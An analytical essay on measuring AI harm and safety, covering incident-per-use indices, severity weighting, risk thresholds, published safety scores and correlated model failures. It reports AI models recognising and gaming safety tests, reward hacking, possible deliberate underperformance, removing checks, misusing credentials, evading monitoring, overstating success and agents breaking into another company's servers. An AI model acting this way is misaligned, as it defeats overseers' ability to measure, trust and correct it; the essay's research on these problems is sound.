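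Dividing each series by its value in a base year preserves its growth. A common alternative gives each series' lowest value a score of 0 and its highest a score of 1. That works for comparing countries in one year, but here it would hide how much each series grew, because a series that doubled and one that grew 25-fold would both go from 0 to 1.

### The result

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its initial level and the usage index rose to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 19.6 percent of their 2023 level, a drop of about 56 percent a year.

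Incidents still nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If the index tracked real harm, the total harm people suffered would have grown as much, even if each use had become safer.

The two growth figures also show how quickly incidents rose as use expanded. If incidents are proportional to use raised to some power c, then

c = ln 3.77 ÷ ln 19.26 = 0.45

Incidents would grow in proportion to use if the exponent were 1, and would not grow with use if it were 0. At 0.45, incidents rise by about 37 percent each time use doubles, and are about 2.8 times as many when use grows tenfold.

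American roads had almost the same exponent between 1921 and 1972, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. Any two data points give an exponent, and the index has only three, one per year. The road exponent later turned negative, so there is little reason to project 0.45 into the future.

### How the average changes the answer

Suppose one measure of use doubles and another grows 25-fold. The arithmetic mean of the two growth factors is 13.5, and the geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 25, is 7.1. If incidents tripled over the same period, incidents per unit of use would fall to 22 percent of their old level with the arithmetic mean and 42 percent with the geometric mean.

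The arithmetic mean has a further problem, which is that it depends on the year chosen for rescaling:

| Method | Average in 2023 | Average in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2023 to 1, arithmetic mean | 1 | (2 + 25) ÷ 2 = 13.5 | 13.5 times |
| Set 2025 to 1, arithmetic mean | (0.5 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.27 | 1 | 3.7 times |
| Geometric mean, either year | – | – | 7.1 times |

With an arithmetic mean, the fastest-growing series dominates if the first year is set to 1, and the slowest-growing has the most influence if the last year is. With a geometric mean, a doubling counts the same in every series, and the index shows the same growth whichever year is set to 1. The geometric mean seems the better default for series that grow at such different speeds, although it fails if any value is zero.

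A series with no value for the base year can also distort the index. Suppose two series grow fourfold between 2023, the base year, and 2024, and a third begins in 2024. If the analyst sets the third series to 1 in its first year, the average for 2024 is (4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3, which is a quarter lower than the average of the first two, although no series fell. The analyst could instead start the third series at 4, which assumes that it had grown like the others, or leave it out.

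Another option is to estimate the missing value. Trout and colleagues did this for one period of Anthropic's account bans in 2024, by extending a straight line backwards. The OECD handbook quotes two statisticians who called such estimates "both seductive and dangerous", because they make incomplete data look complete. It recommends testing how much the result depends on them. Estimation can't make it possible to index Anthropic's child-protection reports to 2023, because the company made none that year and indexing would require dividing by zero.

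These choices seem to have affected the published index. Three incident series have at least some data for 2023. If their simple average in 2025 is 3.77, they add up to 11.31, and removing one could raise the average to at most 5.66. But Trout and colleagues report 5.94 after removing the AI Incident Database. Their usage index has the same problem, since removing ChatGPT users raises it from 19.26 to 33.58, while a simple average could rise only to about 24.

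The incident figures do fit the second row of the table above. Two comparisons elsewhere in the appendix imply that the database's count grew about 2.2-fold and lawsuits about threefold. The index with both of those removed, leaving only company disclosures, is 145.8, which gives the OpenAI series. Setting each series to 1 in 2025, averaging whatever exists for 2023 and then calculating the growth gives:

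| Incident series | Published index, 2025 | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.77 | 3.76 |
| Without OpenAI | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 5.94 | 5.93 |

This is an inference from rounded results, but such a close match is unlikely to be chance. Under the method Trout and colleagues describe, the same three series would average about 50, not 3.77. The usage index would also change, but the published figures don't give enough information to recalculate it, so the corrected ratio is unknown.

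The 145.8 compares an average of three OpenAI channels in 2025 with only one channel in 2023, so it isn't a real growth rate. An average dominated by that number would be worse than the published one. But if the reconstruction is right, Anthropic's disclosures don't affect the 2025 result, and OpenAI's mainly add a value close to zero to the 2023 average, which raises the final index by about half. The rest of the index comes from news reports and lawsuits.

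### What the leave-out tests can detect

To check robustness, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing each of the nine series in turn, then every possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants.

With one series removed, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2 percent of its 2023 level (without ChatGPT users) to 30.9 percent (without the AI Incident Database). The corresponding exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. The ratio rose in only one variant, which left out both the database and the lawsuits, so its numerator was the 145.8 from company disclosures. Trout and colleagues reasonably attribute this rise partly to the missing data. Those two are the only incident series with complete records for all three years, and removing both makes the index unusable.

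The 45 variants are much weaker evidence than 45 separate studies, because any two share most of their data and nearly all divide a numerator that grew a few-fold by a denominator that grew much more.

Besides removing series, the OECD handbook recommends changing the rescaling method, the weights, the type of average and the treatment of missing values, and allowing for errors in the data. Uncertainty analysis varies these together to find the range of plausible results. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which of them contributes most to that range. For this index, the treatment of 2023 would probably matter more than removing any single usage series.

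These tests would not detect a problem shared by every series, or by the two that matter most. For instance, journalists and lawyers could be picking up a smaller share of AI harms each year because AI failures have become routine. Usage grew 19.26-fold and recorded incidents grew 3.77-fold, so the true rate of harm would be unchanged if the share recorded had fallen by about 80 percent, for example from 10 percent to 2 percent. That would be a very large fall in two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, and that it outweighs the effect of greater media interest. For chatbots and self-harm, however, reports grew faster than the estimated harm, so the direction of the bias probably differs between subjects.

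### Does it measure how often AI goes wrong?

The four incident series count very different things. The database mostly records alleged harms, the companies' figures include harms they prevented, and a lawsuit is a claim that a court may reject. Trout and colleagues therefore call the construct validity of their incident index weak.

Use is a particularly poor denominator for lawsuits, because the filter kept cases about training data, including copyright claims. A newspaper that sues over the copying of its articles has the same complaint however many messages people send the finished chatbot. Dividing such suits by use makes AI look safer as use grows.

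Trout and colleagues argue that their finding is cautious because they count prevented harms, which inflates the incident index. This is true only if the inflation grows over time, because a constant bias doesn't change the growth rate.

The OECD handbook states that robustness does not guarantee a sensible index. It puts the definition of the concept first, and suggests comparing the finished index with something it ought to predict. Its example is an index of countries' technological achievement, which accounts for 47 percent of the variation in income per person among rich countries. Abraham and colleagues made a comparable check for one of the AI series, and found that self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database barely followed California's mandatory collision reports. Nobody has made such a comparison for the full incident index, partly because there is no trusted record of AI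 harm to compare it with.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures and can't simply be added as a correction afterwards. The events and the use should therefore come from the same systems, people and period. The choice of pairing makes a large difference:

| Incidents | Use | Years | Incidents grew | Use grew | Ratio at the end | Exponent |
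|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 2.2 times | 25 times | 8.7% | 0.24 |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 3.0 times | 25 times | 12.1% | 0.34 |
| Incident index | Usage index | 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19.3 times | 19.6% | 0.45 |
| Harmful chatbot replies about self-harm | Conversations about self-harm | 2024–2025 | 1.7 times | 3 times | 56% | 0.47 |
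| OpenAI moderation and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% | 0.93 |

The first two rows show the largest improvements but are the least convincing, because they divide incidents that mostly involve consumers by spending by businesses. The fourth row uses estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, which match one harm to exposure to that harm but depend heavily on OpenAI's test results.

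The last row is the only one in which both figures describe the same company's service. OpenAI's moderation figures grew nearly as fast as its message count, so the ratio fell by only 12.5 percent in a year, compared with 56 percent a year for the full index. The two figures still don't match exactly, because some of the moderation figures cover only the EU while the message count is worldwide.

Better detection could also mean that violations per message fell by more than the ratio did. The ratio is violations per message multiplied by the share that OpenAI catches. If the company caught 40 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025, violations per message would have fallen to 58 percent of their 2024 level (87.5 × 40 ÷ 60). If it caught 50 percent and then 40 percent, they would have risen by about 9 percent. Trout and colleagues favour the first explanation, and companies do tend to improve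 their filters. OpenAI could help settle the question by checking a random sample of conversations each year with the same rules, which would give a rate that does not depend on how many violations its usual filters catch.

### Counting how bad the incidents are

In the index, a wrong answer about a refund counts as much as a death. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of failures by AI agents that has the same limitation. The catalogue gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims there were.

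Counting cases instead of records can give a very different result. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and the number of matching records rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025. They also used a language model to estimate how many cases each record covered. The estimated total rose from two cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an increase of at least 5,000-fold. Nearly all of the increase came from two records that each described a large number of cases together.

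Trout and colleagues think that the worst incidents are getting worse. Their examples begin in 2022 with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, claiming it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have since brought wrongful death cases that could each settle for millions.

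These examples are weak evidence of a trend, because the largest loss tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if the typical incident stays the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, the typical largest loss grows in proportion to the number of losses, so a 3.77-fold rise in incidents would make it about 3.77 times as large. With the exponent of 0.55 that Wheatley and colleagues found for nuclear accidents, it would be about 11 times as large. Trout and colleagues make a better argument from what the systems can now do. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems could cause losses that a customer service chatbot could not.

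A severity-weighted index would replace the count of incidents with the sum of their weights, where each incident i has a weight wᵢ for the harm it did. The ratio becomes Σwᵢ ÷ use, which equals the ordinary ratio multiplied by the average weight of an incident. The ordinary ratio in 2025 was 19.6 percent of its 2023 value, so harm per use would have risen if the average incident in 2025 was more than 5.1 times as harmful as the average incident in 2023.

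Suppose the incidents in the index had been 100 events in 2023 and 377 in 2025, and an analyst weights them in dollars, using the US Transportation Department's $14.2 million for a death:

| Type of incident | Weight | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor loss | $1,000 | 94 | 340 |
| Serious loss | $100,000 | 5 | 31 |
| Death of one person | $14.2 million | 1 | 6 |
| Total harm | – | $14.8 million | $88.6 million |

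Total harm rises sixfold, so harm per use falls to 31 percent of its earlier level instead of 19.6 percent. Deaths make up 96 percent of the total in both years, so the other 470 incidents barely affect the total. One more incident in 2025 that killed 20 people would raise harm per use to 131 percent of its earlier level. A severity-weighted index is closer to what people care about but far noisier, because a single incident can change it sharply, just as one crash can change a year's airline death rate.

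It seems better to publish a separate rate for each band of severity, alongside the dollar total, than to grade severity from 1 to 5 and average the grades. Averaging could reduce the noise, but a death would count as only five times as bad as a minor billing error. With separate rates, a reader could see whether deaths were rising while minor errors were falling. It also seems better to show the rarest and worst events on an F-N curve.

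Weighting needs information that the present databases often lack. For each incident, an analyst would have to know:

- how many people it affected and what each of them lost
- whether the harm happened or somebody prevented it
- when it happened, since a lawsuit may come years later
- how much of the harm would have occurred without AI

The last item is the hardest. If a person in crisis talks to a chatbot for months and then dies, a court may take years to decide what difference the chatbot made, but the analyst needs a weight long before then. The analyst could calculate the index twice, once with a low weight for disputed cases and once with a high one, and publish both results.

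Insurers could supply some of this information, because they investigate claims and record what they pay. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public reports with insurers' private records. The Closed Claims Project did something similar for American anaesthetists. In its records, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent of claims in the 1970s to 32 percent by the 1990s, a change that a plain count of claims would miss. But the average payment on paid malpractice claims later rose, so an index weighted by payouts could have moved in the opposite direction from one weighted by injuries. Claims would also leave out most harm to people who never sue. They would omit losses that policies exclude too, and this gap matters more as insurers remove AI risks from their ordinary cover.

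## Which indicators aim to warn before harm occurs?

An index of incidents rises only after something has gone wrong. Banks and engineers also watch key risk indicators, measurements that tend to worsen before a loss. Each has a threshold and an action to take when the measurement crosses it. A bank might track the share of borrowers who are a month late with a payment, and stop offering a type of loan if the share passes 3 percent. A power company might inspect a turbine at one level of vibration and shut it down at a higher one. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. If the bank acts at 2 percent, it will avoid more bad loans but turn away more people who would have repaid.

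### From threshold to action

Malcolm Murray, head of research at the nonprofit SaferAI, proposed an index of key risk indicators for AI in May 2025. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator that measures how well the safeguards work. When a model becomes more dangerous, its safeguards have to improve enough to keep the expected harm below a limit the developer chose beforehand.

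Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to break into company networks, and the developer will tolerate an average of two successful break-ins a year. The average is

break-ins = attempts × share of attacks the model can complete × share of misuse the safeguards miss

The share of attacks the model can complete is the risk indicator, and the share of misuse the safeguards miss is the control indicator. The limit of two break-ins links them:

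| Attacks the model can complete | Misuse the safeguards may miss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

If the safeguards miss 3 percent of misuse, the developer has to act once the model can complete more than 6.7 percent of attacks (2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.03)). The developer could improve the safeguards or offer the model only to approved customers. If approval cut the attempts to 100 a year, the same safeguards would be good enough until the model could complete 67 percent of attacks. But nobody knows the number of attempts, and the success rate on test attacks may not match the rate on real networks.

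OpenAI uses named levels instead of a formula like this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, a level none of its earlier public releases had reached. In response, it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and let only a small, separately approved group use a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

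*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers base risk levels on expected harm and specify in advance how they will respond to each level. Committing in advance matters because a company with a finished model has a commercial reason to reinterpret its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause when a model nears a danger threshold, in some cases on the grounds that competitors might not pause. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, and that xAI has no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses a threshold. Banks' key risk indicators require a response when a threshold is crossed, so a threshold without such a procedure does not count as one.

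### Scores from tests of behaviour

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index that scores models from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the six tests behind it:

- The Virology Capabilities Test measures how useful a model is for biology questions that could serve medicine or weapons.
- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards.
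- Humanity's Last Exam compares a model's stated confidence on hard academic questions with its accuracy.
- MASK measures how easily pressure makes a model give answers it has reason to think are false.
- Machiavelli looks for strategic deception in text-based scenarios.
- TextQuests Harm counts deliberately harmful actions in text adventure games.

The index is the plain average of the six scores, so a 30-point change in any one score moves it by 5 points. If a new model became 30 points more helpful to someone building a biological weapon and 30 points less overconfident about exam questions, its index would stay the same. The six separate scores are more useful for warning than the average.

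When the index launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, at 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. Their developers have since released several newer models. The Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan, an AI security company, is more recent and covers 17 indicators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports its results for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on the indicator for attacks that hide malicious instructions in a model's input, which succeeded 2.3 percent of the time.

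Gray Swan developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, whose models it also grades. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. The results show no sign of favouritism, since an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, at 94.3 percent.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies instead of models. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point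 scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
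| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F |

OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. If the six areas count equally, a single reviewer could have closed that gap by grading OpenAI one step higher in three of them. Large differences, such as the one between Anthropic and xAI, are much more reliable. Outsiders can't check how far the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

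The institute argues that keeping its indicators largely stable lets readers follow each company over time. Of the current 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition. The two new ones cover major incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised Anthropic over military work, so a grade could have changed because the institute added an indicator.

Some indicators have little to do with how a company builds its models. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The grades also measure a company's practices rather than how dangerous its models are. A careless company with a weak model may pose less risk than a careful one with a model that can break into computer networks.

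### Clocks and expert rankings

The business school IMD launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024, modelled on the Doomsday Clock for nuclear war. Midnight is the point at which AI systems beyond human control could do serious harm. The first four settings were 29, 26, 24 and 20 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2025). IMD moved the clock to 18 minutes in March 2026, and it was still there in early September (IMD, *AI Safety Clock*).

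IMD staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts judge how sophisticated and autonomous AI is and how far it can act in the physical world. The clock's four-minute jump in September 2025 reflected, among other things, the release of GPT-5, military AI, and China's first shop for humanoid robots. IMD publishes no formula for converting these events into minutes. Because a minute on the clock doesn't correspond to any amount of risk, it would be meaningless to extrapolate from its 11-minute move in the first 18 months and predict that it will reach midnight in 2028.

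Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that critics have called the original clock a stunt and compared it to the boy who cried wolf. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* (2026) points out that the clock moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near misses. IMD replies that its own clock is meant to start discussions, not to forecast, and that combining independent judgements is safer than trusting one method. That is generally true of independent judgements, but without the individual assessments nobody can tell how much the experts agreed.

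*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert ranking led from MIT, helps in deciding which risks to monitor first. A ranking can't show whether the total risk is growing, because every risk on the list could double without changing the order. IST (2025), an American security think tank, has started a similar project on policymakers' views of how much risk is worth taking.

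### Probabilistic risk assessment

Researchers have begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method behind the Reactor Safety Study, to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each pathway and record their evidence. A report card then combines the estimates for the whole system.

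A pathway for a rogue AI agent might have five steps: the agent is capable of an attack, it attempts one, monitoring misses it, containment fails, and the attack does serious damage. If the estimated probability of each step could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 (3⁵). If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical error would be a factor of about 12 (3 to the power of √5). But they probably aren't independent, because an agent that can evade monitoring may also be better at escaping containment.

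Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often a new model will attempt something no earlier model has tried. Gradual loss of control is even harder to quantify because it may have no single starting event that can be given a yearly probability. A written pathway still lets critics dispute one step at a time. For now, the method works better for finding the weakest safeguard than for estimating the total risk.

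### Do safety scores merely track capability?

A safety test can mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge rose closely with capability, so a developer could have claimed progress on safety just by training a larger model. Scores on the Machiavelli benchmark and a measure of overconfidence did not rise in this way.

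The Risk Index includes both kinds of test that passed this check, and its launch results suggest that its scores don't simply follow capability. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in the centre's capability rankings but ninth for safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind in capability and first for safety. Two models are weak evidence, but Gray Swan's results also suggest that more capable models aren't always safer. Two capable closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had higher rates of reward hacking than the open models near the bottom of the list.

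The company grades are more ambiguous. The three companies at the top also make many of the most capable models, perhaps because rich companies can afford both research and large safety teams. An analyst could partly separate safety from capability by predicting each model's safety score from its capability and publishing the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If models of a certain capability average 70 on a safety test and a new model of the same capability scores 74, its developer can fairly take credit for the extra 4 points.

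### When models recognise a test

A larger problem is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 5 percent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 10 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 18.5 percent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5). If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 60 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 11 percent. An analyst would report a 41 percent improvement even though the rate in real use was still 20 percent.

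Models do seem to be getting better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

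Safety tests can overstate a model's risk, although people usually fear that they understate it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

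The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of those in which they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the right objective and fell substantially when it was told the wrong one. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the gap between test cases and real ones, because those cases were only approximately matched.

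An informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found an error in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line, which said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57 against 53 percent). The line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The experiment was a couple of days' work and used only one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

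A model that recognizes a test could also underperform and stay below a capability threshold. OpenAI's biology tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra slightly behind its predecessor on one set of tasks, while an outside evaluator found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed the tests and underperformed. The results may differ simply because the evaluators used different tasks, but possible underperformance matters for any safeguard that starts only when a score crosses a threshold.

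cheema gives Anthropic credit for measuring awareness and objects that its system card hardly estimates how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That seems a fair complaint. A reader who knows only the 43 percent can't tell whether to raise or lower the other scores in the card.

### Aiming at the score

Developers can see the same tests as everyone else and can train models to pass them. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the environments in peralice's benchmark. Its average cheating rate was about 10 percent, a third of that of Opus 5.5, the next-best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, and peralice judged that it exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. The two models tied at 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tests. This pattern could arise because Fable 5.2 was trained against obvious traps or because it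 recognizes them.

A company's safety grade can rise because it publishes a more detailed document, even if its practices stay the same. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because its framework became more detailed. Meta may also have become safer, but a more detailed framework isn't enough to show that.

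OpenAI replies that fixed tests still help to compare models and to spot when a new one is worse than the last. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out two further methods: monitoring during training and use, and auditing by AI agents that search for failures. According to Infobae, the auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. Such searches are harder to train against than a fixed list of questions, but they don't give a failure rate, because the number of failures found depends on how hard the auditors look.

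### Before the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The clock had moved two minutes closer to midnight in March, but there is little reason to treat that move as a warning of the attack, because the clock had moved forward at every update since its launch. It had not moved again by early September, nearly two months after the attack.

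The Future of Life Institute's index, published in the month of the attack but based on earlier evidence, ranked OpenAI second overall and first for risk assessment. In the same report, the institute advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployments before broad internal use. That advice was closer to a useful warning than any of the grades. Capability tests had also already shown that a model could do this kind of damage, though not that agents would do it unasked. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance.

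The most relevant data may have been inside OpenAI. Tang (2026) writes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that the company's report on the attack admitted earlier cheating, which became known only after an outside company had been harmed. A monthly rate of cheating in tests, with a threshold at which the tests would stop, would have been a key risk indicator in the ordinary sense. Outsiders can now calculate something similar from real use. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent and severe overstatement of success in another 2 percent or so. That study appeared in August, too late to count as a warning, and its sessions came from a public dataset and one organisation's own agents.

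### Forecasts that someone checked

One episode can't establish predictive validity. A fairer test is to write down many predictions and check them later, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did for OpenAI's models:

1. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the current model and removed the last reply.
2. They had the unreleased model write a new reply.
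3. They used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, such as deceiving the user about tools.
4. After release, they counted the same misbehaviour in real conversations.

The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13, close to chance. The model also identified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

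The simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, which favours that assumption. Among rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Direction is the more relevant measure for an early warning, because assuming no change can never give one. The simulation predicted direction well.

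The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also leave out business customers and coding agents, so they provide little evidence about the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. Even with broader coverage, the method could not rule out very rare harms, because by the 3/n rule, 100,000 replies with no harmful cases rule out only rates above about 3 per 100,000.

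Outsiders can't normally see a company's conversations, but they can use the method on public ones, with less accuracy. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with real rates of misbehaviour. The main worry is that the chats are old and people now use AI differently.

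## Where do harms and gains stop matching in learned systems?

Forecasts based on old conversations work only as long as people keep using AI in much the same way. Any ratio of harm to benefit depends on a broader condition, the symmetry assumption that harms and gains grow with the same exposure and average out in the same way, and that the gains can offset the harms.

Suppose each use of a technology brings an average benefit b and causes an average harm h. After n uses the totals are nb and nh, so the ratio of harm to benefit stays at h/b however large n becomes. Driving fits this assumption fairly well. Doubling the traffic on an uncrowded road roughly doubles both the journeys and the deaths, and one driver's mistake has little to do with another's. AI systems that learn from data fit the assumption less well.

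### Failures that come together

Suppose an AI system handles a million tasks a year, and each task has a 0.001 chance of a harmful failure. The expected number of failures is 1,000 a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)) ≈ 32, where N is the number of tasks and p is the chance of failure. Nearly every year would therefore have between 900 and 1,100 failures.

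Copies of one model share its faults, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose the copies do a million tasks a year, and each task has a 0.1% chance of failure. If failures are independent, the number of failures per year has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. If the failures of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, where N is the number of tasks per year. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any pair of tasks, but it raises the standard deviation to about 3,160. One pattern with this correlation is ten years with no failures and then a year with 11,000.

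| One million tasks | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 3,160 |
| As a share of expected failures | 3% | 316% |
| As a share of expected successes | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The number of successful tasks hardly varies whether or not failures are correlated, but the number of failures can vary greatly when they are. Handling more tasks then does little to reduce the variation. A hundred times as many tasks would cut it from 3 percent of expected failures to 0.3 percent if failures were independent, but with a correlation of 0.01 it would stay at about 316 percent. An insurer therefore spreads its risk very little by signing up more customers who use the same model.

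Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for harmful failures in real use, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may fail less often, but a larger share of their failures may coincide.

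Copies of the same model make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)). A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the models' shared faults. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have done better. All three studies also gave the models identical questions, whereas a million customers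 ask different ones. The correlation between failures across customers is probably much lower, but the example above needs a correlation of only 0.01.

The market for AI models is also concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could harm thousands of insured businesses at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses from a provider's failure for now, which would leave customers to bear those losses.

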